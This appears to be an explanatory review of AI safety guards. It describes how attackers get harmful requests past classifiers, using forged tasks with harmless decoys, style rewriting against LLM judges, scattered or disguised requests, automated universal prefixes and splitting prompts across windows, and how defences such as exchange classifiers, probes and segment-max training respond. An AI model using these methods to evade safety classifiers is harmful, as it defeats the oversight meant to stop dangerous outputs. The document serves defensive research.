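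An attacker might instead try to persuade the guard, for example by telling it to disregard the spoiler. To distinguish these explanations, Kanwat tested 75 harmful requests that an open guard called Shieldstral had flagged with high confidence. The forged task got all 75 past the guard, while an instruction to disregard the request got none through, and neither did harmless filler of similar length. Adding the instruction to the forged task slightly lowered the number that got through, though it should have helped if the attack worked by persuasion.

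Kanwat also varied the decoy. In a smaller follow-up with 39 requests, a harmless decoy got every request through and a harmful one got none. Across 40 decoys, the attack worked less often the more harmful the guard judged the decoy to be on its own. The guard was evidently still checking for harm rather than approving everything, but it was checking the decoy instead of the text it was supposed to judge.

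Even on Shieldstral, this explanation is only approximately right. The guard scored one decoy as almost harmless, at 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. If it had graded only the decoy, nearly every request with that decoy should have passed. Only a third did, and the median score was 0.71, so the original request still influenced the verdict. Kanwat also tried to find the mechanism by swapping parts of the model's internal activity between inputs, but the experiment didn't locate it.

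The explanation fits some other guards badly. On ShieldGemma, a forged task succeeded 84.3% of the time with a harmful decoy and 83.3% with a harmless one, so the verdict hardly depended on the decoy. Plain instructions also got 20.2% of requests past ShieldGemma, compared with at most 7% on the four other guards in the benchmark. The added text made ShieldGemma miss the harm, but probably not by confusing it about which text to grade. Llama Guard 3 was partly vulnerable to any text that followed the request. Harmless text that didn't imitate a task got 41.2% of requests past it, compared with 4.3% for Shieldstral.

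The perfect score on 75 requests is also the most favourable figure for the attack. A similar forged task got 70.9% past Shieldstral in a test with 300 requests from six sources, a looser rule for which ones counted as flagged, and varying decoys. For all five guards in the benchmark, some version of the attack succeeded on at least 93% of flagged requests, but Kanwat picked the best of 52 versions for each guard after seeing the results. A version he chose before the tests succeeded on 72% to 100%.

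One of the five models was OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which receives the developer's policy in a separate role from the user's content and is trained to give the policy priority. The version of the attack fixed in advance still got 71.7% of flagged requests past it, so separating the two by role wasn't enough protection.

Imitating the judge's task worked more often on Shieldstral than imitating its verdict. Kanwat tried four kinds of forged verdict, such as a fake note of approval, and these succeeded on 6% to 19% of 200 requests, compared with 96% for a forged task.

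All of these figures come from tests of the guard alone. An input classifier reads the prompt directly, so the primary model doesn't have to repeat the attack in its output. It still has to answer a harmful request with a forged task attached, and Kanwat didn't test whether it would. STACK's extra strings made its primary models less helpful, so the primary model would probably fail to answer some requests that get past the guard.

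The imitation can reach an output classifier only if the primary model writes it into its own answer, which means copying several lines instead of a short phrase. The imitation of the whole task was between 110 and 210 characters long for most guards in the benchmark, but about 1,350 for Qwen3Guard. Ordinary words are easier to copy than gibberish, and a small copying error may do less damage to an imitation than to a string that a search has tuned token by token. But the primary model could take the forged task as an instruction and answer it instead of repeating it. Kanwat's experiments don't show whether the model would repeat the task or answer it.

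### Answers that score better because of their style

A judge can also give the wrong score because of how a text is written, even when it reads the right text and that text contains no strange strings. Some biases of this kind are well known. Al Masoud and colleagues note, for instance, that the order of two answers can affect which one a judge picks.

BITE, an attack that Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Turning Bias into Bugs*, exploits such preferences deliberately. (The first author is not the Yang who measured how far models' mistakes overlap.) A helper model rewrites an answer in one of eight ways, for example by making it longer or changing its tone, and the judge scores the result. The attack treats each kind of edit as a bet with an unknown payoff. In each round it chooses the edit $b$ with the highest value of

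$$\mathbf{x}^{\top} \hat{\boldsymbol{\theta}}_b + \alpha \sqrt{\mathbf{x}^{\top} \mathbf{A}_b^{-1} \mathbf{x}}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is a numerical summary of the question and the current answer. The first term estimates how much the edit will raise the score, using weights $\hat{\boldsymbol{\theta}}_b$ learned from earlier rounds. The second term, scaled by $\alpha$, is large for edits that the attack has rarely tried on similar answers, as recorded in $\mathbf{A}_b$. The attack therefore favours edits that have worked before but keeps testing the others.

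With 25 attempts per answer, the BITE attack raised scores by 1.3 to 2.0 points on a nine-point scale, depending on the judge. The five judges were o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and large Llama and Qwen models. Scores rose for more than 65% of the answers. The attack also worked on factual questions, where presentation shouldn't matter.

It is less clear how much of the gain comes from biased judging. BITE keeps the versions that score best, and the best of many attempts will look like an improvement even if the edits have no effect. If a judge's scores for equally good answers varied randomly with a standard deviation of half a point, the highest of 25 scores would average almost a full point above the mean. Some of the gain may also come from rewriting that makes the answer better.

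Yang and colleagues ran two controls, one that repeatedly rewrote the answer for clarity and one that chose among the eight edits at random. The table shows automated reviewers' scores for research papers.

| Judge | Original | Repeated rewriting | Random edits | BITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.67 | 6.84 | 7.31 | 7.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.28 | 6.59 | 7.18 | 7.44 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.90 | 8.17 | 8.34 | 8.38 |
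| o3-mini | 7.43 | 7.53 | 7.53 | 7.67 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.01 | 6.37 | 6.43 | 6.50 |

Plain rewriting accounts for about two fifths to three quarters of BITE's gain, depending on the judge. Learning which edits to choose added at most 0.32 points over choosing at random. The judges do seem to respond to style, but any persistent rewriting would have produced a good part of the gain.

Yang and colleagues also subtracted the estimated effect of simple features such as length and headings from the scores, which hardly changed. They conclude that BITE exploits subtler preferences, but the result would be the same if the answers had genuinely improved. Their check that the rewritten answers kept their meaning, which mostly found over 90% similarity, also relied on a language model.

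All the judges tended to score answers higher if they were longer or used italics, but special characters raised scores from Gemini and Qwen and lowered them from o3-mini and DeepSeek. Answers tuned to one judge often failed to raise the score from another, so an attacker would usually need to query the judge they wanted to mislead.

Style is probably the easiest of these triggers to pass through a primary model, because a user can ask for a longer answer or a formal tone, and the model doesn't have to reproduce an exact sequence of tokens. However, BITE's helper model rewrote finished answers, and nobody tested whether a prompt could get the primary model to write in the winning style from the start.

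Yang and colleagues also did not test a safety guard. Quality is a matter of degree, and a point or two can change the order of a leaderboard. A guard instead judges whether a text is harmful, and formatting doesn't make dangerous instructions safe. Style might tip a borderline case, but it would need a much larger effect to get a plainly harmful answer past a guard. BITE also depends on seeing a score after every attempt, while a user of a guarded chatbot normally sees only whether the answer came through. The persuasion attack PAP succeeded against several guards, which shows that wording can affect their verdicts, but PAP changes the stated purpose of a request as well as its style.

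### Making a guard block harmless content

An attacker may want the library's guard to make the opposite mistake and flag text that contains no spoilers. If it did this often, readers would stop using the chatbot, or the library might switch the guard off.

Anyone can easily make a guard block a text by adding a harmful sentence to it. When Kanwat attached a forged task with a harmful decoy to harmless texts, Shieldstral flagged all of them. These were not false alarms, because the combined texts did contain something harmful. To cause a false alarm, an attacker must make a change that a person would consider harmless.

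The altered images in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* meet that condition, because the changes are too slight for people to notice. The attacker posts the images online and waits for other people to use them in their own requests, so they can't know what text will accompany an image. For a harmless image $I$ and a guard $G$ that reads an image together with a text prompt $T$, the attacker therefore looks for a small change $\delta$ such that

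$$G(I + \delta, T) = \text{unsafe} \quad \text{for every realistic prompt } T$$

while no pixel value changes by more than a small amount $\epsilon$. Unlike PRP's perturbation, each change belongs to a single image, but it has to work with many prompts.

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf* describes an attack that alters a harmless image so that the guard labels it unsafe. The attack brings the guard's internal representation of the image closer to those of a collection of unsafe images, so that the altered image picks up what they have in common. Matching a single unsafe image tends to copy that image's peculiarities instead of whatever the guard treats as unsafe in general. A simpler method is to train the change on sample prompts until the guard outputs "unsafe", but it could fail on other prompts. By choosing which unsafe images to include in the collection, the attacker can also influence the reason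 for the block, so that a holiday photograph counts as violence, for example. The user who uploaded it may then face penalties for breaking the rules.

This attack requires the guard's weights. It doesn't involve the primary model, since the guard processes the image first. An output classifier that takes only text would never receive the altered pixels.

An attacker could set off an output classifier in someone else's conversation only by getting the trigger text into the primary model's answer. They could plant the text on a web page that the model reads for the user, but the model would have to quote it, because a summary would probably lose the exact wording. The image experiments don't test this route.

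## Should the guard see the user's prompt as well as the answer?

A guard that sees the prompt as well as the answer can catch harm that isn't apparent from the answer alone. But the attacker writes the prompt, so they can put text aimed at the guard there, without having to get the primary model to repeat it in the answer.

In the library, a reader could ask the chatbot to call the doctor "the gardener" and then ask who killed the vicar. The chatbot replies, "It was the gardener." Suppose 1,000 conversations contain this reply, and readers had set up the code in five of them. An output classifier receives the same four words every time and has to give the same verdict, so it either passes five spoilers or blocks 995 harmless replies. More training won't fix this, because nothing in the answer distinguishes the spoilers from the harmless replies.

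An exchange classifier sees the user's prompt as well as the answer, but that includes anything the attacker adds to the prompt. PRP's perturbation had to be short enough for the primary model to copy. Text aimed at an exchange classifier can be longer because the primary model doesn't have to copy it, though the model must still give a useful answer with that text in its prompt. The same text might also fool an input classifier, which is why McKenzie and colleagues left exchange classifiers out of STACK's target.

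### Anthropic's separate guards of 2025

Anthropic first tried to divide the work between two guards. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., January 2025) describes a method that starts from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what content to permit and restrict. A language model without safety training writes example prompts and answers that cover the rules. The developers then translate the examples, paraphrase them or add known jailbreaks, and fine-tune the guards on the result. To cover a new kind of harm, they can change the rules and generate new examples.

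The input classifier read the whole prompt, while the output classifier read only the answer. At each token, the output classifier estimated whether the complete answer would be harmful, so it could stop the primary model partway through. Sharma and colleagues anticipated coded answers, so they trained the input classifier to block prompts that set up a code or ask for an answer that nobody could understand without the prompt. In the library example, the input guard would have to block the request to call the doctor "the gardener", because the output guard could do nothing about it later.

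Researchers invited 405 people to try to make a guarded prototype answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most questions in a field. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got answers to all ten that were even half as detailed as an unguarded model's. But the prototype also refused many harmless requests. A later version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on real traffic and 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The 3,000 hours of human attacks were on the prototype, so the evidence for the later version's strength comes from automated tests, in which it refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without guards.

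### Harm that neither guard could see

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported two kinds of attack that got past this arrangement. A reconstruction attack breaks a harmful request into pieces and scatters them through harmless material, such as computer code. The input classifier does not flag the pieces, and the primary model puts them back together. An output obfuscation attack gets the primary model to disguise its answer, for example by giving dangerous chemicals innocent names.

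The two kinds of attack work well together, because scattering the request hides it from the input classifier and disguising the answer hides it from the output classifier. A guard can learn to recognise a standard encoding from the answer alone, so a better output classifier would stop some of these attacks, but not those where the key to the disguise exists only in the prompt.

Such attacks can make the primary model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. This loss is less reassuring for newer models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that 28 jailbreaks lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's score by an average of 33.1% relative to normal, but lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by only 7.7% at its highest reasoning effort.

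Cunningham and colleagues replaced both guards with one exchange classifier. It first assesses the prompt alone, as an input classifier would. It then reads the answer alongside the prompt, in small batches of tokens as the primary model writes it. They found that their existing input classifier already worked without special training when they showed it the answer as well.

Reading both the prompt and the answer helps the guard catch reconstruction attacks. The guard may still miss the scattered request at first, but once the primary model starts to reassemble it, the text often resembles the ciphers that the guard has learned to block.

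### Thirteen vulnerabilities and two

Cunningham and colleagues again paid people to attack the systems, this time with eight target questions. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew out answers to more than five of the eight with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Attackers found 13 such vulnerabilities in the separate guards over 695,000 queries, and 2 in the exchange classifier over 226,000. The exchange classifier's rate was about half that of the separate guards, at 0.0088 per thousand queries compared with 0.0187.

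The counts are too small to establish that the exchange classifier was better. It received 24.5% of all the queries. If the two systems had been equally strong, each of the 15 vulnerabilities would have had a 24.5% chance of being in the exchange classifier, and the chance of finding two or fewer there would have been

$$\sum_{k=0}^{2} \binom{15}{k} \, 0.245^k \, 0.755^{15-k} \approx 0.25$$

A difference this large in the exchange classifier's favour would therefore appear by chance about one time in four. Even that estimate assumes every query is an independent attempt, but one person may send thousands while refining a single idea.

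The systems also guarded different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the separate guards and Claude Opus 4 for the exchange classifier. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this difference matters much, because Sharma and colleagues found that a system's strength depends mainly on its classifiers.

The classifiers also differed in size, which is harder to dismiss. The old output classifier was a smaller model than Claude Haiku 3.5, the basis of the exchange classifier, and the new system cost 50% more to run. Some of the improvement could have come from using a more capable model to read the answers, whether or not it also saw the prompts. Testing one classifier on the same answers with and without their prompts would isolate the effect of seeing the prompt. Without that test, the gardener example and the attacks that exploited the same gap are a better reason to show the guard the prompt than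 the comparison of 13 with 2.

### Cutting the cost with a cascade

A more expensive guard is a problem for a company that has to run it on every conversation. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the cost with a cascade, in which a cheap classifier checks everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to an expensive one. Their cheap classifier cost about a third as much as the expensive one and passed on about 10% of traffic. If running the expensive classifier on everything costs 1, the cascade costs

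$$\frac{1}{3} + 0.10 \times 1 \approx 0.43$$

and the cheap classifier accounts for 77% of that. With newer classifiers and more efficient software, the whole system cost 5.4 times less than the original exchange classifier.

A cascade combines its members in the opposite way from a pipeline with guards on both sides. In such a pipeline, an attack has to get past every guard. In a cascade, it succeeds if either classifier misses it:

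$$P(\text{miss}) = m_1 + (1 - m_1)\, m_2$$

Here $m_1$ is the chance that the first classifier, which uses less compute, misses an attack, and $m_2$ is the chance that the second misses an attack passed on to it. If these are 2% and 5%, the cascade misses 6.9%. The first classifier therefore has to flag exchanges very readily. It can do this because its false alarms lead to a second check instead of a refusal.

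The cascade had 5 high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost exactly the same rate as the exchange classifier. None of the paid participants found a jailbreak that drew out answers to every question in nearly as much detail as an unguarded model would give. Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for this system, using automated tools and substantial effort.

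### Reading the primary model's own activity

The next saving came from using work the primary model had already done. As a language model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

$$P(\text{harmful}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^{\top} \boldsymbol{\psi}_t + b)$$

In this formula, $\boldsymbol{\psi}_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ are learned values, and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. The primary model has already processed the prompt and its answer so far, so the activations can reflect both. The probe therefore does the job of an exchange classifier without a second model. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate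 guard with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

Training a probe to work during generation is awkward because the labels describe whole exchanges. Two answers might both begin "The novel opens in a quiet vicarage", and only one go on to name the murderer. Ordinary training would push the probe towards calling the shared opening 50% harmful. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving each token a weight in the training loss proportional to

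$$e^{\bar{z}_t / \tau}$$

where $\bar{z}_t$ is the probe's raw score averaged over the last 16 tokens and $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights differ. They set $\tau$ to 1. A token with an average score of 3 then counts about 1,100 times as much as one with a score of −4, so the probe pays almost no penalty for calling the harmless opening harmless. The averaging also prevents a single odd token from triggering a block.

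On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the best probe missed about 1.4% of attacks, nearly as few as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions. Combining the probe with a separate classifier worked better than using either alone or combining two separate classifiers. The probe's scores also correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than the two separate classifiers' scores did with each other.

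The probe is an exception to the advice to build guards from unrelated models, since it depends entirely on the primary model and still added more than a second external classifier did. The test is limited, though, because the researchers chose the combination's weights using the same exchanges on which they report its success. Those exchanges also came from attacks on earlier systems, so nobody had designed them to fool a probe.

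A probe may also be less exposed to the attacker's text than an ordinary exchange classifier. The text affects the activations, but the primary model needs those same activations to answer the harmful request. A string that removed all trace of the request from them would probably leave the model unable to answer it, though this is an inference. However, the probe uses one weighted sum of the activations, so an attacker would only need to lower that sum while the model still understood the request.

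### The production system

The final system puts the probe first in the cascade. It monitors everything and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines their raw scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

A string that lowers the classifier's score can therefore still fail if the probe's score is high enough.

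The table compares the four systems, with cost measured relative to the separate guards.

| System | Model it guarded | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teaming queries | Relative cost | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
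| Cascade of two classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is in compute, which fell about 40-fold from the exchange classifier to the final system. The final system's refusal rate of 0.05%, or one query in 2,000, is also low enough that most users will never notice it. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of queries, and both systems without a probe refused less than the final one. Most of the apparent improvement in refusals therefore came before the exchange classifier.

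People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak that answered all eight questions at half the detail of an unguarded model. This is a good result, but a single vulnerability gives only a rough estimate of the underlying rate. A system with the same rate as the separate guards would have about a 12% chance of showing one or no vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries. The researchers had also replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards to favour universal attacks, so the last two rows of the table come from a somewhat different test than the first two.

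### An automated search succeeded where people had mostly failed

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced that an automated search had found universal prefixes that got past deployed guards at Anthropic and OpenAI. These prefixes are fixed texts placed before a harmful question. The search is the one by Davies and colleagues in which the only feedback is whether the guard flagged each query. AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports average scores for technical detail on biological misuse questions that the search had not used.

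| Target | Average score | Best of 50 attempts per question | Queries | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers | 25.5% | 39.9% | 660,000 | $330 |
| Constitutional Classifiers, with better prompting of the primary model | 68% | 80.4% | as above | as above |
| GPT-5's input classifier | 75.6% | 94.3% | 800,000 | $210 |

Without a prefix, the average score against Constitutional Classifiers was 0%. The prefixes served only to get past the guard. A basic jailbreak written by a person overcame the primary model's own refusals, which AISI describes as a much easier task.

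The attack cost very little compared with the rewards of up to $35,000 that Anthropic had offered human attackers, but the search against Constitutional Classifiers sent more than three times as many queries as everyone who attacked the production system in the table above. AISI could do this because its accounts were exempt from bans. It expects that repeated flags would have got a standard account banned, so monitoring across many queries is an important part of the defence. The method also took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. The result therefore shows that a capable group can defeat these guards if nobody stops it, but not that an ordinary user can.

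Zhu and colleagues confirmed that an exchange classifier is vulnerable too. They ran the same kind of search against Anthropic's deployed guards and kept 135 prefixes from a single run. They then sent 25 harmful biology requests to each of three Claude models, choosing a prefix at random for each request, and scored the exchanges with the newest deployed exchange classifier. The classifier failed to block 92% to 100% of the requests, depending on the model.

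That range means at least 23 of 25 requests for every model, so the small sample hardly matters. It is less certain how many of them produced harmful answers, because the measure counts every exchange that the guard didn't block, which may include some in which the primary model refused. The prefixes reduced the models' scores on harmless questions by less than 5%, so the models could still work with a prefix added.

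The danger of letting the guard see the prompt is that the exchange classifier reads the prefix along with the answer, so the prefix can distort its verdict on the answer as well.

The obvious response is to run both kinds of guard. An attacker would then need a prefix for the exchange classifier and a disguise or PRP-style perturbation to get the answer past the output classifier. Cunningham and colleagues mention this combination but tested the exchange classifier alone because that was simpler. Zhu and colleagues also used only an exchange classifier, so their results don't show how many answers an additional, answer-only guard would have stopped. It might stop many of them, since these prefixes leave the question unchanged and don't require a coded answer. But STACK defeated guards that read different texts by attacking the guards one at a time, which is a reason not to expect too much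 from the combination. A second guard would also add refusals and running costs.

### When the guard reads a long prompt in pieces

Seeing the prompt helps only if the guard sees it as the primary model does. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Overflow*, point out that many input classifiers are small models that can read only a short stretch of text at once. They give the example of Llama Prompt Guard 2, which reads 512 tokens at a time, while GPT-5.1 can take in 400,000. For a long prompt, the usual solution is to cut the text into windows, score each one separately and block the prompt if any score is too high:

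$$f_G(p) = 1 \quad \text{if} \quad \max_j \, s(w_j) > c$$

Here $s(w_j)$ is the guard's score for window $w_j$, and $c$ is the cut-off. If a harmful request is spread across five windows that each score 0.2, and $c$ is 0.5, the highest score is only 0.2 and the prompt passes. The primary model reads the five windows together and can recover the request.

Overlapping the windows catches a request that falls across a boundary, but not one spread across many windows. Combining the scores differently also helps little, because a window's score doesn't capture what its words would mean alongside those in another window. In the reconstruction attacks on Anthropic's input classifier, by contrast, the guard received all the pieces at once and failed to connect them.

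Zhou and colleagues report that the most successful version of their attack got every prompt past guards from Meta and IBM. Their evidence that the primary model would then do as asked is weaker. They found that Gemini 3 Pro and two open models identified the malicious intent of the prompts that got through. This shows the models could piece the request together, but a model that recognises malicious intent may well refuse.

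Lowering the cut-off would be an expensive remedy. A prompt of 400,000 tokens fills about 780 windows. If a harmless window has just a 0.1% chance of triggering the guard, and the windows are independent, the chance that at least one of them does is

$$1 - 0.999^{780} \approx 0.54$$

so the guard would block more than half of all harmless prompts of that length. The developer is under pressure to raise the cut-off for long prompts, exactly where the evidence of harm may be thinnest.

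A guard that can read as much as the primary model avoids the mismatch but takes more compute to run. A probe avoids it with less compute because it uses the activations of a model that has already read everything. However, Cunningham and colleagues limited the exchanges in their probe comparison to 20,000 tokens, so their figures don't measure how well a probe works on much longer ones.

### What Anthropic runs now

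Anthropic appears to still combine a probe with a classifier. According to NeuralTrust, a company that sells security for AI systems, the guards against cyber misuse on Claude Opus 5 run a probe on all traffic and send suspicious conversations to a trained language-model classifier.

Anthropic's newest system cards, the safety reports released with its models, show the company accepting more false alarms in exchange for safety. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model released with two levels of protection. The public gets Fable, whose cyber classifiers Anthropic expects to block some harmless requests, while approved users can get Mythos, which has looser guards. Three weeks later, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 announced a temporarily wider safety margin against cyber jailbreaks while Anthropic works on reducing false alarms.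 Opus 5.5 has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.1, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 has the same chemical and biological protections as Opus 5. Anthropic found no evidence of a jailbreak that it rates as critical for either Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. However, the company has an interest in that conclusion, and whether anyone finds such a jailbreak depends on how hard they look.

False alarms can be rare overall and still be frequent for particular users. The blogger thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 5* that safety classifiers triggered on 5% of the FrontierBench benchmark with Opus 5, down from 42%. Both figures are far above the 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues measured across all traffic. The systems and policies differ, but a refusal rate averaged over everyone's conversations is a poor guide to how often a biologist or a security engineer is refused.

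Guards can also fail for reasons unrelated to what they read. In the 2025 test of Constitutional Classifiers, one apparent universal jailbreak exploited a software error that sent participants up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, describes a larger gap, in which the biological classifiers did not cover contractors' conversations for 11 months.

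Anthropic has also begun using the primary model as a judge of its own conversations. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) append a short instruction after each answer, and Claude then outputs whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request and how urgently a person should review it. The model has already processed the whole conversation, so the check adds little computation and there is no window mismatch. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so harm that both missed doesn't count against the method.

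A 1% false-positive rate would be too high for a guard that blocks answers, since it would stop one harmless conversation in 100. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that self-assessment only marks conversations for later review and that Anthropic still relies on its other guards to block harm as it happens. Anthropic also acknowledges that the method can miss harm when a user deliberately tries to evade it. If a prompt has already misled the primary model into answering, the model still has that prompt in its context when it writes its assessment.

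## Can the guard be trained to resist?

A developer whose guard fails against an attack can change the text around the guard or retrain it. Kanwat tried both on Shieldstral. This open guard tends to grade a harmless decoy when an attacker adds an imitation of its task (a forged task) after a harmful request.

### Measures that need no training

The simplest defence is to add a sentence to the guard's policy telling it to disregard instructions in the text it checks. Kanwat found that this made no difference. That fits his explanation of the attack, because a forged task doesn't need to include an instruction to disregard anything. Escaping the brackets around the attacker's labels, removing the labels, or delimiting the text with a random marker did little better, with 88% to 93% of requests still getting through.

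Boundary tokens are a stricter kind of delimiter. Kanwat reserved two tokens that typed text can't produce and put one on each side of the text under review. An attacker can't forge these tokens, but the guard has never learned what they mean. Attacks succeeded 76.8% of the time with them and 75.0% without them. Developers also have to choose the tokens carefully, because on ShieldGemma, typed text can produce 242 of the 249 tokens added to the vocabulary.

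Another option is a detector that flags any text containing something like a label or a chat marker. It stopped every attack of the types its list covered. Of the attacks Kanwat had held back for testing, 23.2% got through, all with labels in Spanish or Chinese. A longer list would catch those, but over-refusal is a bigger problem. On its own, the detector flagged 54.8% of a set of harmless texts with label-like structure, such as forms, FAQs and chat logs. In the library, it might block a reader who pasted in a reading-group worksheet.

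A gentler version splits the text at the same labels, has the guard score each piece and takes the highest score. This flagged only 9.8% of the structured harmless texts, but it missed the same foreign labels and needed an extra run of the guard for every piece.

### Segment-max training

Training can teach the guard to apply that highest-score rule without splitting the text. Kanwat's method, segment-max self-distillation, starts with a frozen copy of the original guard, the teacher. The developer writes the training attacks, so they know where the original text ends and the decoy begins. The teacher scores each part alone and then the whole text, and the highest of these scores becomes the target:

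$$t = \max\{f_0(c), f_0(s_1), \ldots, f_0(s_k)\}$$

Here $t$ is the target score, $c$ is the whole text, $s_1$ to $s_k$ are its parts, and $f_0$ is the teacher's score, from 0 for harmless to 1 for harmful. The student, which is the guard being trained, receives only the whole text and learns to output the target score.

The table shows three examples with invented scores. The last column gives a simpler target, called the clean copy, for which the teacher reads only the original text.

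| Original text + attached text | Original alone | Attached alone | Whole text | Segment-max target | Clean-copy target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request + harmless decoy | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Harmless question + harmless decoy | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Harmless question + harmful request | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.03 |

In the first row, the forged task has fooled the teacher into scoring the whole text at 0.05, but the request alone still scores 0.96. The student pays a penalty of

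$$-\big[t \ln p + (1 - t)\ln(1 - p)\big]$$

where $p$ is the student's own score. If the student also answers 0.05, the penalty is 2.88. If it answers 0.96, the penalty falls to 0.17. The second row teaches the student that a forged task alone isn't a reason to block a text.

The two methods differ in the third row. The clean-copy target is 0.03 even though the text now contains a harmful request, so the student learns to ignore whatever follows a forged task. An attacker could then open with a harmless question, add a forged task and put the real request last. This problem wouldn't show up in the first row, where both methods give the same target.

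The formula includes the whole text because two harmless-looking parts can be harmful together. If the parts score 0.2 and 0.3 alone and 0.8 together, the target is 0.8. The target reflects combined harm only if the teacher already detects it, and Kanwat didn't test attacks that split a request into pieces.

### Results on attacks held out of training

Kanwat trained the guard on 5,000 texts, each in its original form and in two variations, most of which were attacks. He added 1,250 harmless texts with label-like structure. A training run took about 17 minutes on one consumer graphics card. For the main test, he kept whole types of forged task out of training, including some label formats and languages, along with half of the decoys and forged questions.

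| Defence | Held-out attacks that succeeded | Structured harmless texts flagged | Harmless texts with a harmful decoy flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 5.8% | 100% |
| Structure detector, then guard | 23.2% | 58.6% | 100% |
| Guard scores each piece | 23.4% | 9.8% | 100% |
| Segment-max training | 0.8–1.6% | 5.0% | 100% |
| Segment-max training with boundary tokens | 0.9% | 5.8% | 100% |
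| Clean-copy training | 2.1% | 5.2% | 0.8% |

Segment-max training nearly eliminated these attacks without flagging more of the structured harmless texts. The boundary tokens made almost no difference here. Clean-copy training looks nearly as good in the first column, but its results in the last column confirm the blind spot.

The success rates count only requests that the guard flags when there is no attack. The trained guard still missed more than half of ordinary harmful texts, because it was trained to copy a teacher model that also misses them. Its accuracy on ordinary text changed little, but the test set was too small to rule out a modest loss. All the held-out attacks placed the forged task after the request, as did about 95% of the attacked training examples.

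The method had a larger side effect on Llama Guard 3. In a simpler test that reused the same decoy for each type of attack, training cut the attacks' success rate from 82.0% to 2.5%. However, the guard flagged 22.5% of harmless texts that carried a forged task with a harmless decoy, up from 2.4%. On Shieldstral, the same kind of false alarm rose only from 0.2% to 0.7%. Kanwat doesn't know why the two differ. Few ordinary users would write a text like that, and Llama Guard 3's false alarms on ordinary harmless texts fell slightly, from 16.9% to 15.0%. The extra false alarms would mainly affect people whose work involves such text, such as developers asking for help with a guard's template.

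### When the attacker can see the score

The held-out attacks were new to the guard, but they couldn't adapt to it. Kanwat therefore gave an automated search access to the trained guard's score. The search began with 20 random attempts, kept the best, changed one or two details and tried again, up to 300 times per request. It got 47 of 50 requests past the guard with segment-max training, and 34 of 50 past the guard that also had boundary tokens.

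A second search tried 684 attacks on each request without using the score to choose the next attack. It succeeded on only 4 of 50 requests against either guard, so the number of attempts can't explain the first search's success. The first search could use the score to choose attacks, but it also had 500 real user prompts to use as decoys, and every winning attack used one. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two advantages.

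The forged task came before the request in 34 of the 47 successful attacks on the guard without boundary tokens, but in only 162 of the 10,000 attacked training examples. Position can't be the whole explanation either, because the second search also tried putting the forged task first.

The drop from 47 to 34 is the only clear benefit of the boundary tokens, and it comes from one training run of each guard. It may also overstate their value, because Kanwat didn't run a gradient search against the guard that had them. That search succeeded on all 20 requests he tried against the guard without them.

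Some of the remaining weakness does not depend on forged tasks. The search got past the segment-max guard on 26 of the 50 requests by adding only harmless text, compared with 35 for the original guard. The first harmless text tried, chosen before the search had seen any score, worked on 28% of requests against the original guard and 6% against the trained one. So training protects better against someone who makes one attempt than against someone who can make 300 and measure each result.

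An ordinary user sees no scores, but the UK AI Security Institute's automated attack on Anthropic's and OpenAI's guards didn't need them.

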